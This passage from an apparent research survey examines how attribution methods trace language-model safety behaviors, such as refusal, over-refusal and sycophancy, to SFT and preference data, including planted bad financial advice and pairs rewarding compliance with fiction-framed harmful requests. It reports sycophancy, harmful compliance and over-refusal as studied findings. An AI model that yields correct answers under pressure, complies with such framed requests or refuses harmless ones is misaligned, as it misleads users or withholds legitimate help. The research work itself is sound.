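The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Multiplying every score by ten would not change the correlation, so a high value does not show whether the scores predict the size of an effect.

The correlations with retraining reported above for ASTRA, SOURCE and MAGIC are of this kind. Measuring them requires many runs: Bae and colleagues retrained 5 to 100 times on each of 100 random sets, or at least 500 runs per task.

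A method can do well on this measure and still fail to find the examples whose removal would change a behavior. Suppose any one of ten near-identical examples is enough to teach the model a refusal. All ten must be removed to change the behavior, but removing a random half of the data takes out all ten only about once in a thousand draws, so the measure would almost never test that case.

The two kinds of test can also rank methods differently. When Bae and colleagues averaged scores over several models, SOURCE had the best linear datamodeling score on every task except CIFAR-10. They then removed the images that each method ranked as most helpful for a test image, retrained the network, and checked whether it now misclassified the test image. On that test, SOURCE did best on CIFAR-10 too.

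### Finding examples, predicting removals and fixing a behavior

Recovering planted examples tests only whether a method can recognize a category, not whether removing those examples would fix the model's behavior.

In the financial advice test, EK-FAC ranked 71% of the bad examples in its top half, and a method that compares activations ranked 68% in its top half. But after retraining without the examples removed using each method, the misalignment rate was 12.2% for EK-FAC and 6.1% for the other method.

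Jiao and colleagues found similar gaps with their benchmark DATE-LM, which tests methods on choosing training data, filtering unsafe examples and tracing facts. No method was best at all three. For Llama 3.1 8B, gradient cosine similarity and activation similarity were equally good at finding the sources of planted false facts. But when they removed each method's ten top-ranked examples per name and retrained, the model still gave the false answers 1% of the time with gradient cosine similarity and 20% with activation similarity.

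On an older fact benchmark, keyword search found 87% of the source texts and LESS found 4%. But removing the examples LESS ranked highest lowered the share of correct answers to 29%, while removing those keyword search ranked highest lowered it to 39%.

For unsafe data, the 30 top-ranked examples were removed and the model was retrained. The table shows how often a judge model gave Llama 3.1 8B's answers the worst safety rating on test prompts from three datasets.

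| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unsafe examples | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |
| All unsafe examples included | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| Top 30 by activation similarity removed | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Top 30 by WildGuard removed | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Top 30 by LESS removed | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |

Removing examples by LESS led to the lowest rates, even though activation similarity had detected the same planted examples almost perfectly. But these results are noisy. On ToxicChat, all three removals produced safer models than training with no unsafe examples, although each left more than half of the unsafe examples in place. On JailbreakBench, removing examples by activation similarity made the model worse. None of these comparisons included a random removal, so we can't tell how much of each change came from the ranking.

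A real trace usually starts from the model's own answers, but most tests in DATE-LM looked for training examples similar to held-out examples from the same unsafe dataset. When Jiao and colleagues used a small model's own unsafe answers as the target instead, the detection score of LESS on JailbreakBench fell from 1.000 to 0.002, no better than chance.

Choosing data to improve a skill is a different task. Jiao and colleagues selected 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples to improve Llama 3.1 8B on a particular exam. LESS and gradient cosine similarity did no better than random selection on any of three exams.

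### Relevant examples without the target property

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained before scoring anything, to find out which data a behavior depended on. In one of their small models, removing sentences with constructions such as "not anymore" lowered accuracy on those constructions from 86% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They could therefore be fairly sure that the model had learned the constructions from those sentences.

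Facts were harder to isolate. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every Wikipedia sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and many that mentioned only one. This lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the data by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%. The model knew 261 of the 3,221 facts only when the removed sentences were in its training data. Some answers improved, which can happen when the removal makes a competing answer less likely. For example, a model trained without "Warsaw" in its data can become more likely to pick Prague as the Czech capital.

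On average, influence functions gave higher scores to sentences with the target property than to other sentences, but the top-ranked examples often lacked it. For Wikipedia facts, 19% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact and 66% mentioned only one. Also, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. Among grammatical features, influence functions did worst on reflexive pronouns, where keyword search did perfectly.

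These figures probably understate how many of the top-ranked sentences influenced the model, because a sentence about Paris alone may help it learn that Paris is in France. Removing the top-ranked sentences and retraining would settle the question, but the study did not do this. It also used a single seed and did not examine when in training the model saw the relevant sentences.

### Rewriting answers instead of deleting them

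Luo and colleagues asked whether training examples that have little effect when deleted might still be useful for changing a model's behavior. They focused mainly on abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to score 64,000 SFT examples and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They tried four changes on each group: deleting the examples, doubling their weight, replacing their answers with refusals, and replacing their answers with statements of compliance. After each change, they retrained from the base model.

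Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight or the number of examples did not help. Replacing the selected answers with refusals worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after this replacement. "Top-ranked" means the examples that EK-FAC predicted to raise abstention most.

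| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top-ranked rewritten | Bottom-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The difference makes sense if one treats rewriting as deleting one example and adding another. For a prompt $x$ with original answer $y$ and new answer $y'$, the influence function predicts

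$$\text{effect of deleting} = s(x,y), \qquad \text{effect of rewriting} = s(x,y) - s(x,y')$$

Suppose deleting the original example would lower abstention by 0.1 points, while adding a refusal to the same prompt would raise it by 2. Replacing the original answer with that refusal would then raise abstention by 1.9 points, 19 times the size of the deletion effect. The increase comes from the refusal, which was not in the original data.

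A successful rewrite is therefore evidence about how to change a behavior, but only weak evidence about where the behavior came from. The ranking did help, because rewriting random examples had smaller effects. Many of the selected prompts contain unanswerable questions, so their resemblance to the target may explain part of the difference. When Luo and colleagues instead used a probe for unanswerable questions to choose examples, replacing the answers with refusals had much less effect. They suggest that there was little to change because many of those answers were already abstentions.

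A repeat of the experiment tested safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. Replacing the answers in the top-ranked examples with compliant ones lowered the HarmBench safety score from 0.84 to 0.42, while doing the same to random examples lowered it to 0.63. On WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.33 with the top-ranked examples and 0.35 with random ones, so the ranking made almost no difference there. Deleting the top-ranked examples lowered both scores by less than 0.02.

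Replacing the top-ranked answers with refusals raised the WildJailbreak score to 0.88. But the XSTest score, where higher is better, fell from 0.52 to 0.25, which Luo and colleagues interpret as over-refusal. In the abstention experiment, OLMo 2 1B's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples caused a similar fall, so the ranking did not cause the drop.

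Rewriting the training examples does not always change the model's behavior either. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training data, and the retrained model used bold as often as before.

### Tests for a value that changes

The checks above remove data from a whole stage and usually measure the model when that stage ends. Both choices can mislead if an example's influence changes during training. In the earlier one-parameter example, the parameter is at 0.651 after the refuse steps and at 0.227 after the comply steps. Removing the refuse steps and measuring after the first stage gives an effect of −0.651. Rerunning the second stage before measuring gives an effect of −0.227. Moving the refuse steps to the end would raise the parameter's final value from 0.227 to 0.651 without adding or removing any data.

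Removing data during only part of training shows when it matters. Lee and colleagues did this in their toy network. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) instead increased the share of selected data in a language model's training. It grouped examples by when a reference model had learned them, then resumed training for 10,000 steps from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. At later checkpoints, the most useful group was one the reference model had learned later, so a ranking from one checkpoint could be out of date at the next. For a safety trace, researchers could replace the top-ranked pairs with ordinary ones in an early, middle or late window, and make the same number of random replacements in each window as a control.

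Retraining with data moved earlier or later tests whether its position in the run matters. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. This data included refusals and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. Before it was introduced, the models trained only on safe data.

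With ordinary text generation, the models that first received safety data after 20% or 60% of training were usually the safest. After further training on harmless mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. But with a generation method that discards continuations the model associates with harmful text, including safety data from the start worked best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn that association. Starting early did not noticeably reduce general ability, and over-refusal under ordinary generation was slightly lower.

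This is direct evidence that timing can affect safety behavior, but models that started seeing safety data earlier also saw more of it. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so quantity alone is unlikely to explain the results. A cleaner test would give every model the same safety examples and change only when they appear in training. The experiment also moved whole data sources, so it does not test whether an attribution method can find the important examples within them.

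Repeating the later training stages shows whether an effect lasts. Sam and colleagues put each of their pretrained models through the same instruction tuning and mathematics training. Bae and colleagues removed images from the first of two training stages and then repeated the second. A developer who has traced a refusal to SFT data can likewise repeat SFT without the top-ranked examples, use the new checkpoint as both the starting point and the reference model for DPO, and measure refusals after each stage. Reinforcement learning needs further controls because the altered model also generates different answers to train on.

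No published study appears to have applied any of these three tests to safety examples selected by an attribution method. Repeating later stages is probably the most urgent test for developers, since they release the model from the last stage.

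## Tracing refusals and compliance with harmful requests

The clearest successes in tracing safety behavior to real post-training data involve refusals. In two projects, one on preference pairs and the other on SFT examples, researchers removed the top-ranked examples and retrained the model. This changed the refusal rate more than removing random examples did.

### Harmful requests with a word limit

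The SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B both refuse to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "(no more than 50 words)" was added to the end of the request, the DPO checkpoint complied in 95 of 100 attempts, while the SFT checkpoint still refused every time.

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire noticed this pattern in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. They took 120 harmful requests with such an instruction from it, generated 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini judge the answers. They also found the same change between SFT and DPO with more naturally worded requests and in OLMo 2 32B, where it was stronger. Nobody planted this behavior, so it is a more realistic test of attribution than most.

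The preference data contains 378,000 pairs. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The highest-graded answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one was drawn at random from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs with their probe, with LESS and with a judge model. They then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in the rate of harmful answers |
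|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% |

The falls are relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data, so more than a third of the behavior remained after the first removal. Xiao and Aranguri also removed random pairs as a control. The probe's ranking worked best at 30,000 pairs, but LESS and the judge did better at the smallest size tested, so the very top of the probe's list may not contain the most influential pairs. The probe's main advantage is that it costs less than a tenth as much as either alternative.

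Swapping should have a larger effect than removal. At the first step of DPO, a swapped pair has exactly the opposite gradient, so swapping removes the pair's original push and adds an equal push in the other direction. That would double the effect if effects were additive, but a rate cannot fall by more than 100%. As with rewritten SFT answers, the added push makes swapping weaker evidence than removal about where the behavior came from. Reading the pairs gives better evidence of mislabeling. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complies with a crude or demeaning request, such as a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the rejected answer declines.

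Removal had little effect on instruction following or school mathematics, while swapping slightly lowered the mathematics score. The study's main text reports that removal did not worsen over-refusal, but its appendix reports that removal and swapping both increased it slightly.

Xiao and Aranguri selected the four models with the largest share of their chosen answers in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs. They then dropped every pair in which any of the four had written either answer. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this would remove about 37% of the data, more than four times as many pairs as the other removal, so the larger fall is not evidence that selecting by model is more precise. Each ranking method produced a different set of four. The most effective set came from a variant of the probe that scored each pair by its similarity to the closest of the 150 example prompts instead of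 to their average.

### Seven behaviors in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee tried to filter behaviors out of SFT data. To make repeated training affordable, they started from OLMo 3 7B's mid-training checkpoint and trained a small set of added parameters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the Think SFT data. They looked for behaviors that differed before and after SFT and settled on seven:

- using bold and other structured formatting
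- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- giving answers friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each behavior had its own 100 test questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with a probe, a comparison of activations, EK-FAC and a judge model, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model.

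For six of the seven behaviors, filtering generally worked no better than removing random examples. The one apparent exception was for ethical frameworks, in the model that had barely learned to act as an assistant. Filtering reliably reduced only refusal, and the probe and the judge were the most effective methods.

Most surprisingly, when Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples chosen for validating feelings, the retrained model still told users that their feelings were valid just as often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples (50 in total) combine "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". For presenting both sides, they also removed data in increasing amounts. The behavior declined, but removing examples by the judge's ranking never worked better than removing them at random.

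They then trained models only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. These models still picked up the six behaviors other than refusal, though they used bold and validated feelings less than the model trained on the full sample. Refusal did not increase. When Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked 25% of examples for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. They report no comparison with adding random examples, which might also have included some refusals. Still, the test shows that refusal depended on data outside the coding set, while the other behaviors depended on it very little.

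To check whether the methods were too weak, Rosser and Lee used each one to remove half of the mixture of bad financial advice and ordinary conversations described earlier.

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Ordinary examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
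| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

The probe and the judge can find harmful data, so their failure on the six behaviors needs another explanation. EK-FAC hardly beat random removal even on the planted data, so its failure on the SFT data is less informative. The planted data was an easy case, because half of the mixture was bad and a judge could easily recognize the bad half.

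Another limitation is that the training run was small. The retrained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official Think SFT model. Behaviors might be easier or harder to filter in a full run.

Readers also objected to the title, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. One called it mildly misleading but welcomed experimental support for what was already "street knowledge". The researchers agreed that their results do not apply to filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned the finding that stripping bold from the training data makes no difference. In a quick replication done with Claude, removing bold from the right data helped. The starting model also used bold in 69% of its answers when given a chat template, compared with 29% in the original experiment, so SFT would account for much less of the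 behavior. The reader warned that the replication might differ from the original in subtle ways.

### The persona explanation

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons filtering failed. The first is that nearly all the SFT data teaches the behavior a little. The second is that the mid-trained model already has one or more assistant personas, each with its own habits. SFT on almost any helpful answers would then bring out a persona with all its habits, including those the SFT data rarely shows.

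Rosser and Lee favor the second explanation for most of the behaviors. OLMo 3's mid-training data already includes instructions and reasoning traces, some of them from the same source as the SFT data. If the personas come from there, the mid-trained model should show the behaviors once it acts like an assistant. In one test of this, they started the model's reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening in its training data. In the other, they counted only the answers that worked as assistant answers. Both changes moved the mid-trained model's scores toward those of the SFT model, and for some behaviors they closed the gap completely. A clear gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, and the "Okay" opening did not increase refusal at all.

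In another test, they cut off answers from the official SFT model just before a behavior appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that the mid-trained model already had most of the behaviors, but that refusing and validating feelings came from SFT.

They also repeated part of the experiment from a checkpoint before mid-training, training for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better in this setup, especially for validating feelings, and training on a single kind of data reproduced the behaviors less well. Both results fit the persona explanation. But the models that scored lower on the behaviors often acted less like assistants in general, so filtering may have weakened the assistant role instead of removing one habit.

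Experiments on Gemini suggest that a behavior can depend on particular answers even when deleting them has almost no effect. In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written to 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's answer, the original answer in OLMo's data, or both mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with the originals removed the habit, but dropping the prompts barely changed it.

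One would expect this pattern if the rest of Gemini's answers suggest the same habit and the replacement answers contradict it. Someone relying on a removal test would wrongly conclude that those 734 examples don't contribute to the habit. However, the researchers doubt that a single "Gemini persona" explains everything, because the three traits they studied responded differently to changes in the prompts and in the model that wrote the answers. The persona explanation is plausible for many habits, but nobody has yet shown which features of the data determine the persona a model adopts.

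### Predicting the loss of refusals before training

Goodfire's later work tries to predict what a preference dataset will teach before anyone trains on it. Bhalla and colleagues analyzed the 259,842 usable pairs in Dolci, the dataset behind OLMo 3, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the activations of a Llama 3.1 8B SFT model. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Group features that tend to be active together, which gave 814 clusters.
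2. Group preference pairs by the features in both answers combined, ignoring which answer was chosen. Each group then contains pairs with similar content.
3. For each pair $i$ and feature cluster $m$, calculate $u_{i,m}$, the share of the cluster's features that appear in the chosen answer minus the share that appear in the rejected one.
4. Compare the average inside each group of pairs $B_k$ with the average outside it:

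$$\text{predicted shift} = (\text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ inside } B_k) - (\text{mean of } u_{i,m} \text{ outside } B_k)$$

As an invented example, suppose refusal features appear at a rate of 20% in the chosen answers to requests framed as fiction and 50% in the rejected ones, a difference of −0.30. In the rest of the data, the rates are 6% and 4%, a difference of +0.02. Subtracting the second difference from the first gives −0.32, which predicts that DPO will make the model less likely to refuse requests framed as fiction. An average over the whole dataset could easily miss this effect. The subtraction also removes differences that affect all pairs, such as longer chosen answers.

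Bhalla and colleagues then ran DPO and measured how the features in the model's answers changed. The predictions matched these changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9. A second version of the method, which groups the data by features of the prompts, reached 0.58. Many of its groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The test prompts came from Dolci, and the experiment measured changes in the same features used to make the predictions. The 0.9 therefore doesn't show how accurately the method would predict a refusal rate on new harmful requests.

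As predicted, DPO made all four models tested (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3.1 32B) refuse harmful requests less often. They also refused harmless requests less often, so part of the change was a general shift away from refusing, in line with the drop in safety-related values during the same stage.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), a summary that also advertises the company's software, describes some of the preference pairs responsible. In one, the prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks a rogue AI to find a dealer in some substance. The chosen answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. The SFT model had refused a request about an illegal weapon modification, but after DPO the model similarly accepted it because it was supposedly for a thriller.

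The summary presents this tracing as a way to gain both safety and performance. The results in the paper are more mixed. Filtering the data can stop a model from learning to comply, but it adds no new reason to refuse. Only a method called reward shaping raised the refusal of harmful requests fairly consistently across the four models without also raising the refusal of harmless ones. It corrects the reward using a score $s$ for an unwanted property of an answer. In DPO, one can write this as an extra term in the margin $m$:

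$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m + \lambda\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big)$$

Suppose $s$ measures compliance with harmful requests and the extra term is 2 for a pair whose chosen answer complies. At the start of training, that pair's weight drops from 0.50 to 0.12. For a pair whose chosen answer refuses, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88, about seven times the complying pair's weight. Filtering can only reduce the complying pair's weight to zero, while shaping also increases the weight of pairs that teach refusal. Shaping is therefore useful for repairing a model, but its success is weaker evidence than filtering results of how much the original complying pairs contributed.

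Goodfire found one case where filtering failed. A group of preference pairs in Dolci concerns fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The chosen answers contain the scene, and the rejected ones are refusals. Bhalla and colleagues removed examples of this fan fiction by searching for typical wording, but DPO still made the model more likely to write it. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the SFT model already had the tendency, and that related preference pairs, perhaps ordinary fan fiction, were enough to strengthen it.

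### How one refusal affects other requests

Training on one refusal can also change how a model treats unrelated requests. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, measured this for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. They first built a simple formula to predict refusal from 75 sparse features, chosen because they were more active on either harmful or harmless prompts. Let $X$ hold the activations of those features on several thousand test prompts and $Y$ the log-probability that the model begins its answer with "I can't". The formula's weights are

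$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I$$

A positive weight means that the feature predicts refusal. Habibi and colleagues then took a single training step on one SFT example and measured the changes in $X$ and $Y$. The weights change by approximately

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big(\underbrace{X^\top \Delta Y}_{\text{refusal changes}} + \underbrace{\Delta X^\top Y - \Delta U\,W}_{\text{features change}}\big)$$

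An example can therefore change the formula by making the model more or less likely to refuse the test prompts, or by changing how the model represents them.

They applied this to 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 helpful answers to harmless ones. One feature responds to requests that characterize religious or ethnic groups. The original model often failed to refuse these requests. The refusals and the helpful answers changed this feature's activation by similar amounts, but the refusals raised the probability of "I can't" more, so they did more to link the feature to refusal.

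A training example often has effects well beyond its topic. A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between violent scenes and refusal, as one would hope. It also pushed features for religious groups and harmless trivia questions toward refusal, and a feature for copyright requests toward compliance. A refusal to answer a question about sexual anatomy had its most unusual effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. Such an example could contribute to over-refusal even though its prompt looks sensitive.

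Habibi and colleagues removed examples with misdirected effects and retrained the model. The counts below are for 100 harmful and 100 harmless test prompts, and are calculated from the precision and recall they reported.

| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Without examples flagged by a numerical rule | 96 | 36 |
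| Without flagged examples that human reviewers confirmed | 96 | 28 |

Removing examples after human review kept almost all of the safety gain and prevented about a quarter of the refusals of harmless prompts. Removing them by the automatic rule made little difference. The experiment used only one seed and had no random removal for comparison. The removals also changed the balance between refusals and helpful answers in the training data, which could by itself affect over-refusal. The formula is also only a rough summary of the model. It correctly predicted whether the model would refuse for 64–70% of test prompts, depending on the set, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for 50–68%. The method is more convincing as a way to choose examples for people to inspect than as an explanation of the model's decisions.

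### Why refusal may be easier to trace

Refusal differs from the behaviors that resisted filtering in at least three ways, though no experiment has separated their effects.

Refusals are explicit in training examples. A refusal usually declines in its first sentence, so a probe or a judge can recognize it, and most coding answers contain nothing like it. By contrast, a liberal lean or a habit of presenting both sides can appear faintly in thousands of answers on other subjects.

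Preference data also often pairs a refusal with a compliant answer to the same prompt, so the probe method can cancel out their shared topic. Goodfire's traces have this advantage, but Rosser and Lee's do not because they used SFT data.

Both successful traces searched the stage in which the behavior changed. Rosser and Lee's mid-trained model rarely refused, and adding a word limit did not yet make OLMo 2's SFT model comply with harmful requests. Removing data from a later stage cannot undo what a model has already learned. The stage to search may differ for other models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares production versions of two Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and SFT. The production and SFT-only versions had similar rates of over-refusal and unsafe answers, so a search for the source of Gemini's refusals should probably start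 no later than SFT.

Two of the failures show that none of these conditions guarantees a successful trace. The fan-fiction pairs were explicit and directly contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer, but the model already had the tendency before DPO. Validating feelings seemed to arise during SFT and has recognizable wording, but removing the top-ranked examples did not reduce it. Perhaps the model also learned it from sympathetic answers that never use the word "valid".

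### Why compliance won in OLMo 2

Even a successful removal explains only part of the model's behavior. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped preference pairs by their similarity to changes in the model's answers, they found one group in which the chosen answers comply with harmful requests and the rejected ones refuse, and another with the labels reversed. The second group should have taught the model to refuse, yet the model became more compliant.

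The probe's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pairs are about equally extreme, with similarities to the behavior vector of 0.59 and −0.63. Some of the lowest-ranked pairs even reward excessive caution, such as refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

Suppose 55 of 100 otherwise similar pairs favor complying and 45 favor refusing. By the earlier formula for swapped labels, training settles at a margin of $\log(55/45) = 0.20$ in favor of complying. Removing any ten of the 55 complying pairs brings the margin to zero, although those ten are no different from the other 45. If the dataset had no refusing pairs, the top of the ranking would look the same, but removing ten pairs would do very little. The model's preference for complying depends on the number and strength of the pairs on both sides, so the top-ranked list cannot explain it.

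The list also doesn't show why the OLMo 2 model needs a formatting instruction before it complies. The complying pairs may contain more such instructions, and many of the top-ranked ones do specify a tone or format. Or harmless pairs may have taught the model to give formatting instructions a high priority, which then led it to comply with harmful requests that included them. Goodfire's published tests changed pairs from the top of the ranking or dropped whole models, so they cannot distinguish these explanations. A more informative experiment would repeat DPO four times, removing in turn the complying pairs, the refusing pairs, both groups, and harmless pairs with formatting instructions. If compliance remained high with both groups removed, the cause would have to be elsewhere in the data.

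## Tracing sycophancy

People who label preference data sometimes favor an answer because it flatters or agrees with the user. If sycophancy comes from such labels, an attribution method should be able to find the pairs responsible. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* by planting labeling errors and searching for them.

### Planted labeling errors

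Min and colleagues used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated every answer's sycophancy from 1 to 5. The researchers swapped the labels where the chosen answer was less sycophantic than the rejected one by under 1.5 points. This changed 4.17% of the pairs, or about 625. They trained a reward model on the altered data.

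The influence function estimated how each training pair affected the reward model's loss on 171 held-out pairs whose chosen answers were helpful and less sycophantic than the rejected ones. A training pair that raised this loss was suspected of contributing to sycophancy. The comparison methods selected training pairs for which the reward model's preference was uncertain, or whose activations were far from those of the held-out pairs.

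| Method | Area under the ROC curve | Average precision | Correct pairs flagged when catching 80% of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.711 | 0.121 | 51% |
| Model confidence | 0.585 | 0.064 | 70% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.560 | 0.052 | 76% |
| Entropy | 0.533 | 0.045 | 72% |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.533 | 0.047 | 77% |

The first column is the probability that a method ranks a random planted error above a random other pair. Guessing would give 0.5 on this measure and about 0.04 on average precision. The influence function also found more of the errors than GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro did as judges, at the same rate of false alarms. But to catch 500 of the 625 planted errors with the influence function, a developer would also have to flag about 7,300 other pairs.

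Some of those other pairs really are mislabeled. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original labels, human annotators disagreed with 55 of the 100 most suspect labels, compared with 33 of 100 random ones. Two of the four annotators were authors, but none saw the original labels.

The researchers also swapped the labels of the most suspect 6.26% of pairs in the altered data and retrained. The reward model's accuracy on the 171 held-out pairs rose from 55.6% to 71.9%, above the 62.6% it reached with the original labels. However, the researchers had used those same 171 pairs to choose which labels to swap, and they did not compare the results with random swaps. Accuracy on pairs whose preferred answer was the more sycophantic one fell from 74% to 68%.

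The design makes attribution easier because each planted error conflicts with the rest of the data and with the held-out pairs. Readers can also often see the problem, since many of the most suspect pairs reward excessive sympathy or naive agreement.

### Neutral pairs that teach sycophancy

The preference data for OLMo 3 7B has no such visible errors. Blank and colleagues found that how often the model gave up a correct answer under pressure rose from 12.5% after SFT to 31.6% after DPO, and they looked for the cause.

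The data has two main parts, each with about 125,000 pairs. One contrasts answers from Qwen 3 32B with answers from Qwen 3 0.6B. In the other, GPT-4.1 judged answers from a pool of 23 models. Training on the GPT-judged part alone gave a rate of 21.1%. Training on the Qwen part alone gave 38.1% according to the detailed results, but 35% according to the main text.

Almost none of the pairs resemble the test. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and a keyword search followed by an automatic judge found 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact. In those 11, both answers accept the correction, and the chosen one is simply better written.

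The data might instead reward agreement in general. To check, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how much each answer endorsed the user's position, without telling it which answer had been chosen. About 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one answer endorsed a false claim, it was the chosen answer 10.6% of the time. The content of this dataset should therefore make a model less sycophantic.

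### The ratio between the two writers

DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so a student model can learn how the two writers differ even if no single pair shows the difference clearly. Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen answer and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers to the same prompt, the best estimate of the probability that $C$ wrote $y_1$ and $R$ wrote $y_2$ is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_R(y_1)\,p_C(y_2)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)} - \log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

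The DPO loss has the same form, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of each log-ratio. A student that fits the labels perfectly therefore satisfies

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

DPO makes the model more likely to do whatever $C$ does more often than $R$. In Blank and colleagues' test, Qwen 3 32B ($C$) gave up a correct answer 13.6% of the time, and Qwen 3 0.6B ($R$) did so 0.6% of the time. If the formula applied exactly to these conversations, with $\beta = 1$, DPO would multiply the odds of yielding by 26, raising the SFT model's rate from 12.5% to 79%. Swapping $C$ and $R$ would instead lower the rate to 0.5%.

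The formula describes the training prompts, which rarely include pushback, so applying it to pushback is an extrapolation. Blank and colleagues tested the idea by having pairs of models from the same family write new answers to the same prompts. They predicted the student's sycophancy rate from $\log(s_C/s_R)$. Here $s_C$ is how often the model writing the chosen answers gave in to pushback, and $s_R$ is the same figure for the model writing the rejected ones. The table shows eight of the 16 combinations, with each of these models' rates in parentheses.

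| Writer of chosen answers | Writer of rejected answers | $\log(s_C/s_R)$ | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen 3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | 0.7 | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | 0.5 | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen 3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen 3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
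| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
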